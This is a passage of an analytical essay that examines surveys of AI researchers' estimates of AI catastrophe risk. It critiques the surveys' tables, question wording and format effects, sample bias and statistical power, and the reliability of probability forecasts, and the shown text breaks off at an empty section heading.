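Grace and colleagues' paper has two tables with conflicting results for the same comparison on the long-run value question. The first two rows below come from one table and the last two from the other.

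| Long-run value question, 2023 | Thought less | Thought more |
|---|---|---|
| Gave extremely good outcomes more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave extremely bad outcomes more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for extremely good outcomes | 10% | 15% |
| Median for extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of the more thoughtful group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but it is 5% in the other table. Both medians for extremely good outcomes also conflict with the percentages. A group's median can't be 10% if 68% of its members gave more than 10%, and it can't be 15% if only 41% did.

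The table with the 71% figure must be the wrong one, because it conflicts with the survey's overall results. The more thoughtful group had 1,113 people and the less thoughtful group 621. If the table's shares for extremely bad outcomes were right, about 1,000 people in these two groups would have given more than 10%. But in the whole sample of 2,704, only about 1,030 gave 10% or more. That would leave only about 30 such answers among the other 970 respondents, even though 10% is one of the most popular answers.

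The most likely explanation is that the two percentages in the "thought more" column are swapped and that "more than 10%" should read "10% or more". The paper's text makes the same wording error in its results for the direct questions. With both corrections, 68% of those who had thought less and 71% of those who had thought more gave at least 10% to extremely good outcomes, while 34% and 41%, respectively, gave at least 10% to extremely bad ones. These figures fit all four medians. They also fit the overall result of 38% for extremely bad outcomes if about 37% of the remaining respondents gave 10% or more, which is between the figures for the other two groups, as one would expect.

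The journal version repeats the figures from an earlier version of the paper without correcting them. The survey data are public, so anyone could check the explanation by recalculating four percentages. The group sizes don't seem to be affected, so apparently 40% of all respondents had still thought about the subject a lot or a great deal.

In the corrected figures, people who have thought more about the subject are slightly more worried. The 7-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than the doubling implied by the printed table. Worry may also lead people to think more about the subject.

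The medians hint that people who had thought more about the subject were more sensitive to the question asked. Their median was 5% on the long-run value question and 9% on the direct questions, while the median among people who had thought less was 5% on both. If thinking about a subject settles people's views, the group that had thought more should have differed less between questions. This is weak evidence, because the questions differ in more than wording and medians jump between round numbers. Means for each group on each question would be better evidence.

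### Familiarity with safety research

Grace and colleagues do not report separate estimates for people who work on AI safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how well they knew several ideas from safety research. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at the NeurIPS conference, but most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

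One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's summary describes the 21% as those who had heard of the idea at all, which understates how familiar it was.)

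People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23 (95% interval about −0.40 to −0.05, with 111 people), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement. Field found similar patterns for other statements. Of those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

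Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be true, but a handful of safety researchers could have produced much of the correlation behind this suggestion. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

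Suppose the seven safety researchers rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence 2 points higher than everyone else did, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3. Those seven alone would then produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without them would show how much of it remains.

The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about safety and apply for a safety fellowship. Field acknowledges that the sample was small and that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. The survey's main limit for studying wording effects is that it measured how much respondents agreed with statements, without asking for a probability of catastrophe or varying the wording, so it cannot show whether wording changed their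 answers.

Field's survey included one experiment on how easily opinions move. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no clear effect of any text. This differs from a test of wording, because a new argument may give a person with a settled view good reason to change it. Field doesn't report whether people who knew the safety literature responded differently from people who did not. Only 87 people remained by the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so that comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

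### Researchers and the public with the same two formats

Dreksler and colleagues gave AI researchers and American adults the same questions in both the fixed-years and the fixed-probabilities format, which allows a rough comparison of sensitivity. In May 2024 they asked when an AI system with subjective experience will exist, meaning one that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. These are the median answers:

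| Format and question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years: chance in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Fixed years: chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Fixed years: chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Fixed probabilities: year of 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Fixed probabilities: year of 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Fixed probabilities: year of 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The clearest comparison is for 2100. The median researcher put the chance by then at 90% in one format and 70% in the other. The median member of the public put it at 90% by 2075 in one format but only 60% by 2100 in the other, a gap of at least 30 points compared with the researchers' 20. On these figures, researchers look less sensitive to format than the public.

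But the difference could be due to chance. Dreksler and colleagues do not report a test of whether format affected the two groups differently, and part of the apparent difference comes from the fixed-years medians of 70% and 60%. The corresponding means are much closer, at 61.1% and 57.6%, and differ by only about 1.3 standard errors.

The fixed-probabilities format also probably distorted the public's answers more than the researchers', even if both groups had equally settled views. Respondents had to name a year by which the chance of AI having subjective experience would be 90%, and they could not answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't coherently put the chance above 75% in any year. The median researcher gave "never" a 10% chance, which is just low enough for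 a 90% answer to make sense.

With the two groups combined, format had no significant effect on the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance. This is surprising because Dreksler and colleagues drew their researchers from the same list of authors that AI Impacts had used seven months earlier, when format doubled the forecast time until HLMI. The same population was sensitive to format on one subject and apparently not on another, so sensitivity can't be a fixed trait that researchers gain or lose with experience.

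One possible reason is that the difference between the formats reverses between earlier and later dates. A straight line from a 10% chance in 2030 to a 50% chance in 2050 gives 18% for 2034. When the survey named the year, both groups gave higher probabilities than that for 2034, but lower probabilities for 2100 than the other format implied. These opposite differences can leave the middle of the forecast roughly unchanged. The survey also asked about dates as late as 2100, whereas the HLMI question stopped at 40 years.

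Subjective experience is a poor subject for testing expertise, since training in machine learning may not help much in judging whether a machine can feel. Researchers were no more confident in their forecasts than the public, averaging 52 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 53 for the public. Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers may be unstable because many respondents had not thought much about the subject. Age, the closest measure of seniority in their analysis, did not significantly predict the researchers' forecasts, but this result concerns how high or low the forecasts were, not how much question wording changed them.

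### The missing test

No published study appears to test whether changing a question's wording or format has less effect on AI researchers with more seniority or safety experience. The necessary data have existed since the first AI Impacts survey, for which Grace and colleagues recorded each person's citation count and the number of years since they started a PhD.

Two analyses came close to testing whether seniority or safety experience reduces the effect. The 2016 regression estimated the effect of format while holding seniority constant. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a similar regression for a 2019 survey of authors from two leading machine learning conferences. They found that the fixed-probabilities format made forecasts 57% shorter and that none of the personal characteristics they included had a significant effect.

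Holding seniority constant is not the same as testing whether it changes the effect of format. These regressions estimate one effect of format for everyone, which assumes that it is equally large for a new graduate and a professor. To drop that assumption, an analyst would add a term for the combination of format and seniority:

log(years) = a + b × format + c × senior + d × format × senior

Here "format" is 1 for fixed years and 0 for fixed probabilities, and "senior" is 1 for senior researchers and 0 for juniors. The number c measures the difference in level between seniors and juniors who got the fixed-probabilities format, and b measures how much the format moves juniors. The missing result is d, the difference in sensitivity. It equals a difference between two differences:

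d = (S₁ − S₀) − (J₁ − J₀)

S₁ and S₀ are the senior researchers' average log forecasts in the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, and J₁ and J₀ are the same averages for juniors. Logarithms are useful because format works like a multiplier. If the fixed-years format makes forecasts 2.5 times as long for juniors and 1.6 times as long for seniors, d is ln 1.6 − ln 2.5, or about −0.45. A negative d means seniors are less sensitive to format.

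This difference is harder to measure than the overall effect of format. Suppose N people answer, half in each format, and their log forecasts have a standard deviation of σ. The overall effect compares two averages of N/2 people each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

If half of the people in each format are senior, d combines four averages of N/4 people each, and its standard error is

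√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference between senior and junior researchers' wording effects is twice that of the overall effect if the groups are equal in size, because there are twice as many averages and each comes from half as many people. It is larger if the groups are unequal, reaching about 3.3 times that of the overall effect if seniors are a tenth of the sample. An analysis that compared researchers who had 10,000 citations with the rest would therefore be much less precise than one that split the sample at the median number of citations.

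### Why timing is the better subject

The 2023 survey had about as many answers for testing how question format affects HLMI timelines as for comparing the general and loss-of-control questions. But the effect on timelines is much larger relative to the noise, so a difference in sensitivity between groups would be far easier to detect there. The estimates below assume equal numbers of senior and junior researchers. For timelines, they also assume a σ of 1.4, roughly what the 2016 regression implies.

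| | Format and HLMI forecasts | General and loss-of-control questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in 2023 | 1,712 | 1,982 |
| Overall effect, in standard errors | About 10 | 2.7 |
| Chance of detecting that seniority halves the effect | More than 90% | About 14% |
| Chance of detecting that seniority removes the effect | Almost 100% | About 76% |

For catastrophe, the standard error of d would be about 2.4 percentage points, while the overall effect is only 3.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that seniority halves the effect, a survey would need more than 19,000 answers to these two questions. That is more people than AI Impacts could reach by email in 2023, and most of those it reached did not respond. Finding no difference in the existing catastrophe data would therefore be very weak evidence that seniority doesn't reduce the effect.

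The timing test needs a measure of seniority for most respondents. With only the 229 people in the published comparison by citations, it could reliably detect a difference only if question format multiplied forecasts by about 3.4 for junior researchers and 1.2 for senior ones. AI Impacts could look up citations for more respondents, or an analyst could use respondents' own reports of how much they had thought about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Using those reports is easier but riskier, because taking the survey may affect how much thought people say they had given the question.

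A simpler version of the test, without fitted curves, would compare the share of respondents in each format who give at least a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, these are the people who put the 50% date at 20 years or less. In the fixed-years format, they are the people who put the chance within 20 years at 50% or more. An analyst could calculate the gap between the two shares separately for seniors and juniors, then compare the gaps. If this agreed with the regression, it would show that the result doesn't depend on how the analyst turned each person's answers into a date.

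Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because nobody can randomly assign seniority. Senior researchers may have studied in different regions, and region has a strong effect on forecasts, so the regression could also allow the effect of format to vary by region. Senior researchers might also be less sensitive to format only because they read the instructions more carefully. If so, fewer of them should have given impossible answers, which an analyst could check in the public data.

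Testing whether safety experience reduces the effect would require a new sample, because safety researchers are probably a small part of any general survey of AI authors. If about 1,700 other researchers answered the HLMI question, a survey would need roughly 140 safety researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if safety experience removes the effect of question format, and more than 700 if it halves the effect. Field's averages for safety researchers seem to be based on seven people.

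## Surveys that ask AI researchers in other ways

AI Impacts has worded its catastrophe questions in several ways, but all of them ask for a probability. Other organisations have asked AI researchers whether they agree with a statement about catastrophe, what worries them most about AI, or what they expect other experts to think. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned researchers to these types of question, so differences in the results could come from the sample, the year or the organisation running the survey, as well as from the type of question.

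### A median of 2% in 2019

The survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in late 2019 is the closest to AI Impacts' own. Like AI Impacts, the team, which was connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML and asked them to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes of advanced AI. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

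Part of the gap may come from what respondents had to imagine. Zhang and colleagues described machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a lower bar than HLMI. Machines that meet only this lower bar might reasonably seem less dangerous. But they should also arrive sooner, and respondents gave them an even chance of arriving by 2060, almost the same as the 2061 that AI Impacts had found three years earlier for its more demanding definition.

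The two medians are also closer than they look, because many respondents answered exactly 5%. If nine in every hundred of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents had answered 2% instead of 5%, that survey's median would have dropped below 5%. A modest difference between the samples could therefore explain the 2019 result, even if wording had no effect.

### Agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible

In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked respondents to agree or disagree with a list of statements rather than give probabilities. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

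The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed, and it can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. "Plausibly" has no agreed threshold, so a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40% could both agree, while two researchers who both put it at 3% could give opposite answers.

In AI Impacts' survey of the same year, 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. If language researchers held similar views, some of them must have seen at least a 10% chance of such outcomes but declined to call them plausible. Or language researchers may have been less worried than other AI researchers. We can't tell which from these two surveys, because they differ in both the sample and the question.

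The statement and the AI Impacts question also describe different events. The statement is about decisions made by AI systems, which leaves out a person using AI to design a weapon. It also includes disasters that the AI Impacts question leaves out, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity or permanently disempowering it.

Press coverage also misdescribed the sample. Michael and colleagues had surveyed a whole research field, but Fortune (2023) described the respondents as Stanford researchers, 58% of whom called artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) an "important concern".

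### One worry in the researchers' own words

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them write whatever they liked (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

The team built a list of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This population is broader than the one AI Impacts drew on, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% had jobs that mostly involved AI. The team ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024, about nine months after AI Impacts' 2023 round, and offered no payment.

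O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey (7,595). The 5,318 who finished were 5.3% of those invited, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. AI Impacts, which paid its respondents, had a response rate of 15%.

Of the 4,260, 3,718 wrote something in answer to the open question. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three categories for each answer. These are the four most common worries and the ones closest to AI Impacts' questions:

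| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The paper's summary correctly rounds the existential risk figure from 3.4% to 3%, and the press and the team's own articles have repeated the rounded number. The percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%, which confirms that each is a share of answers and that some answers were counted in more than one category. The 3.4% is therefore about 126 people, or 3.0% of all 4,260 respondents, including those who left the box empty.

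But the category is narrower than the AI Impacts questions, which also cover disempowerment and loss of control. Adding the categories for alignment and control and for disempowerment gives at most 8.4% of answers, and at least 4.0% if the categories overlap completely. The higher figure may be too high, because someone who worries about high-stakes decisions by badly aligned AI may not be thinking of the end of humanity. But it leaves out anyone who was thinking of an engineered pandemic and wrote only "bad actors".

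In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it required judgement. Karanam also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI. But the article's title continues "Our survey suggests not", which is a much stronger claim than the answers support.

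### Why silence is not a low estimate

A question about someone's biggest worry leaves out their other worries. A researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance and is nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation could easily name misinformation, because it is already happening and they see its effects every week. If everyone in the field thought this way, the median probability of extinction would be 5% and nobody would name extinction as their biggest worry. The same researchers could therefore produce both the UCL result and the AI Impacts median.

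The UCL survey itself shows how far an open question can understate a concern. Only 3.8% of the answers to the open question were about inequality. Yet when the survey asked the same people whether they worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, a large majority said yes. Cybercrime is a similar case. It was among the three harms that respondents most often selected from a list, but the open answers about fraud and about security come to no more than 2.1% between them. (Some of the answers about malicious use probably had cybercrime in mind.)

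The low shares of AI researchers who mentioned inequality (3.8%) and existential risk (3.4%) don't necessarily mean that the rest consider these issues unimportant. The UCL team asked directly about unequal effects but reported no such question about extinction, so its data can't show how many of the researchers who didn't mention extinction would call it a serious risk.

A researcher who named extinction may not think it likely. They might put the chance at 1% and still worry about it most, because nothing else would be as bad.

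Some respondents rejected existential risk outright. One, whose answer the paper quotes under malicious use, denied being worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue. Others worried about hype, which made up 5.1% of answers and was more common than existential risk. Even among respondents who considered AGI inevitable, only 5% put existential risk or alignment first, while 2% named hype. Among those who did not consider it inevitable, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype.

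People without an opinion tend to answer closed questions anyway, and asking about catastrophe suggests that the possibility deserves attention. An open question avoids this, so it is a good way to find out what researchers think about without prompting, but it doesn't identify unformed views. Someone who has studied the arguments for years and settled on a 2% risk of catastrophe may have the firmest opinion in the sample and still answer an open question with "job losses".

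Questions about the balance of risks and benefits don't identify people who see a great deal of both. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or equalled the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues cite Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% perceived both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Under Zaller and Feldman's theory, such people should be especially sensitive to wording.

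### The objection to asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they object to AI Impacts' approach. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, although evidence about the risks of new technologies is usually uncertain. In their view, such questions reveal little about how unsure researchers are or how much they differ, and prevent them from describing the risks in their own terms. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

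The part about researchers' own terms is right. A respondent who worries most about the power of large companies can't say so when answering a question about extinction. A reader who sees only the median answer might then assume that extinction is what the field talks about, an impression the UCL survey corrects.

The point about disagreement is weaker. A median or a headline such as "3%" hides how widely the answers vary, but AI Impacts publishes the full set, so anyone can see the range. A single percentage does hide how vague a researcher's own belief is, but asking researchers what worries them most doesn't reveal that either.

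Survey questions can call for a prediction without asking for a number. The UCL survey asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. That is a forecast with no date and, as the team acknowledges, no definition. O'Donovan and colleagues prefer surveys that invite scientists to reflect on their own field, and cite as an example a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known result is that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Those answers are probabilities expressed in words, and readers can't tell whether "unlikely" meant 5% or 40%.

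### Predicting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel includes both technical and non-technical experts, so it isn't a sample of AI researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 15 minutes for AI Impacts' survey.

One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at that time, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, originally presented this as a belief that rapid progress had a 23% chance of happening.

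A predicted share of votes is a different quantity from a probability. Let p be a respondent's probability that progress will really be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share they expect to choose it if it isn't. The share they should expect overall is

E = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This equals p if the panel will judge perfectly, so that a is 100% and b is 0%. Otherwise the same answer of 23% can come from very different beliefs:

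| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* illustrates the problem with a volcano. If a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the volcano has erupted, the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%. A respondent who puts the chance of an eruption slightly above 50% might therefore answer 100%.

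Whether that answer is sensible depends on the scoring. If the organisers penalise the square of the error, the best answer is the expected share, here about 51%, which matches the probability. If they penalise the absolute size of the error, the best answer is 100%. The method can therefore work for an eruption if respondents understand the scoring. It works less well for a scenario that combines novels, household robots and software engineering, because experts may still disagree in 2030 about which description fits.

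Respondents may also misjudge their colleagues' views. Michael and colleagues asked language researchers to guess how many others would agree with their statements, and the guesses were often wrong. For example, respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, were useful.

One of the LEAP report's authors, who was not giving the institute's official position, defended the question in the comments. The author argued that nobody can objectively settle which scenario has come true, and that using the panel's later verdict lets the organisers score and reward answers. The author also argued that the results could be called probabilities if the report made clear that they concerned the best match among three scenarios. The forum post recorded on 2 December 2025 that the institute had gone further and rewritten the sentence, which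 now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its announcement in the same way.

The post's other objection was to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that took an experienced person a day in 2025, and household robots can make coffee. The critic thought the lack of an option for less progress might pull respondents' expectations upwards. The author replied that "best match" covers anything slower, that other questions in the panel allow for a wider range, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. This addresses the lack of a slower option, but not the possible anchoring effect. To test for anchoring, the institute would have to give some respondents different scenarios. The author said the panel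 would include experiments on framing.

The correction doesn't affect what LEAP's experts said about extinction, since the scenarios describe only what AI can do. It is most useful as a warning about reporting, because the institute described an answer to one question as if it were an answer to another. This differs from the problem in the AI Impacts experiments, where researchers may have given different answers to similar questions.

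### Support for slowing down

Researchers' opinions about policy are even less direct evidence of how they estimate risk. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026), Sandle reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems.

That majority includes people who want a somewhat slower pace and people who want a halt, and their estimates of catastrophe could differ widely. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may consider that more than enough reason to slow down. Another may put it at almost zero and want a slower pace to protect jobs. Someone who puts it at 20% may oppose slowing down in one country because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

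The UCL survey had a related question two years earlier. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Opposing maximum speed is a weaker position than favouring a slowdown, because a researcher who was content with the pace of 2024 could have opposed going "as quickly as possible" without wanting anything to change. Support for a slowdown may have grown between the surveys, given how fast AI advanced, but the later survey's figure of more than half doesn't establish that it did.

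### What holds across the question types

AI researchers disagree widely whichever type of question they are asked. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 0% to well over half, about a third of language researchers agreed that a disaster on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, and no single worry accounted for more than 11% of the UCL answers. Differences in wording can't easily explain this disagreement, because people who read the same question in the same survey also disagree.

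Researchers are also more hopeful than fearful on balance. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI were at least equal to the risks. Similarly, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, median probabilities were higher for extremely good outcomes than for extremely bad ones. But when asked specifically about catastrophe, a large minority or about half of respondents treat it as a real possibility, either by agreeing with a statement or by giving a probability of at least 10%.

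Extinction seems to be a common concern when a survey asks about it directly, but a rare one when researchers choose the subject themselves. A survey could test whether the two results are consistent by asking the open question first and then asking the same people for a probability of extinction. If those who hadn't mentioned extinction still gave a median of about 5%, the UCL and AI Impacts findings would be compatible. If they mostly answered 0% or 1%, the difference would come from the people in the two samples or from the effect of AI Impacts' earlier questions.

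The other types of question don't independently support the 5% figure. Asking researchers whether they agree with a statement, what worries them most or whether they favor slowing down doesn't produce a probability, and the one survey here that asked for a comparable probability found 2%.

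## Whether the median can stand for expert judgement

People quote the survey's median of 5% to show what AI researchers think and how likely a catastrophe is. The first use requires answers that reflect what researchers believe, however the question is worded. The second also requires those beliefs to be accurate.

### What a larger sample can repair

A simple model splits each researcher's answer to a catastrophe question into three parts:

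answer = g + w + e

Here g is the group's view, w is the shift that a particular wording causes, and e is the individual's departure from the group. In a large sample the departures mostly cancel out, so the average is close to g + w.

The standard error measures how much of e is left in the average. In 2023, answers to the general question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so with 1,321 answers the standard error of the mean is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points. If all 18,459 people whom AI Impacts reached by email had answered that question, the standard error would have been under 0.2 points.

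The wording effect does not shrink as the sample grows. The mean on the long-run value question was about 7 points lower than on the general question, although differences in definition and question order may explain part of that. A sample of only 11 people would have a standard error of 7 points, so in any larger sample the choice between these two questions matters more than chance variation in who answered. For the 3-point gap between the general and loss-of-control questions, the equivalent sample size is about 50 people.

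Asking the question in more ways improves the estimate more than surveying more people. The means of the four catastrophe questions in 2023 have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If the four were a random sample of the reasonable ways to ask, their average of 14.8% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points from wording alone. That error estimate is optimistic, because all four questions ask for a percentage and mention extinction. They also describe slightly different events, so their means should differ somewhat.

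Even a perfect measurement of g would measure only opinion. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but this depends on people making different mistakes. If a thousand people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the high and low guesses tend to cancel out. But if the jar has a false bottom, nearly everyone guesses too high, so the average is too high as well.

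Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the estimates' accuracy. They write that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question change the answers a lot, even the combined answer is "not an accurate guide". They also call the similarity of the catastrophe answers robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. These statements are compatible because the first is about the risk itself and the second is about what researchers believe.

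### The critics and AI Impacts' reply

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several researchers objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts answered many of the same criticisms in its October 2025 FAQ.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, and that some questions required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents rated risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. But the list also included a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a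 catastrophe, which weakens this defence.

Dietterich's point about the assumption is weaker, because respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence only for the long-run value question, which produced the lowest mean of the four questions.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. AI Impacts partly agrees, and lists as a weakness of the survey that nobody knows exactly which bad outcomes respondents had in mind. But a more specific question might not have led to lower estimates, since the one version that names a cause, loss of control, got the highest estimates.

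Other objections concerned who answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Nobody knows how the ethics researchers would have answered. Mitchell also suspected that junior people were more likely to respond. Heavily cited authors did respond less often, but their answers were similar to everyone else's, so this probably made little difference.

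AI Impacts considers it highly implausible that the median was 5% because people worried about AI risk were more likely to respond. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5% among those who had given the subject little thought. Few such people would take a 15-minute survey out of concern about extinction. The invitation did not mention risk, and varying the logo on the 2022 invitations did not clearly affect response rates.

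This makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one would be enough to move the median. On the long-run value question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. Only 15% of those contacted responded, so the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given at least 5%. A 9-point difference between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible. The median might then be 3% or 4%, still far from zero. It could also be higher than 5%, because people who studied in Asia responded less often and gave higher estimates on the direct questions. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to take part, which would show whether reluctant respondents answer differently.

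Critics also objected to the survey's funding, because some of AI Impacts' money comes from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing one bias only to introduce another. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of manipulation, especially as the data are public, but it doesn't address the milder charge that funders influence which subjects get surveyed. Katja Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask researchers whether they consider existential risk a concern.

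Dietterich and AI Impacts largely agree on the most important criticism. Dietterich doubted that respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, and recommends further analysis over acting on the exact numbers.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

A broader criticism applies to every estimate of this kind, however good the survey. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by using thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but no such theory exists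 for AI. The third is personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record shows skill at estimating the probability of very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher. They conclude that nobody could detect such a habit of overestimating rare events.

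That conclusion is too strong, because their two forecasters answer different questions and luck affects their scores separately. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, which a large tournament could manage. It would show who is good at judging rare events in general, though this skill might not extend to AI.

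The example also fits the survey poorly, because rounding up tiny probabilities can't explain the many answers of 10% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to averaging is harder to answer. They see no reason why combining forecasts should improve accuracy if the forecasters share the same biases. They argue that AI researchers often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who think a technology is that powerful are more likely to think it could be terrible. Surveying more researchers would not remove this shared bias. Researchers could also share the opposite bias, since people who build AI for a living have a reason to believe that their work is safe.

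Discussion doesn't seem to remove the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

AI Impacts gives two reasons for surveying researchers anyway. People used to assume that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed this was false. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, even if they never write it down, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

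The first reason is sound, because it requires honest answers but not accurate estimates. The second doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's concern that governments owe the public an explanation for costly policies, and that a survey average doesn't provide one. A government could reasonably cite the survey when deciding to fund research into the risk, but it would have a much weaker case for setting the budget by multiplying 5% by eight billion lives.

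### Forecasts that have come due

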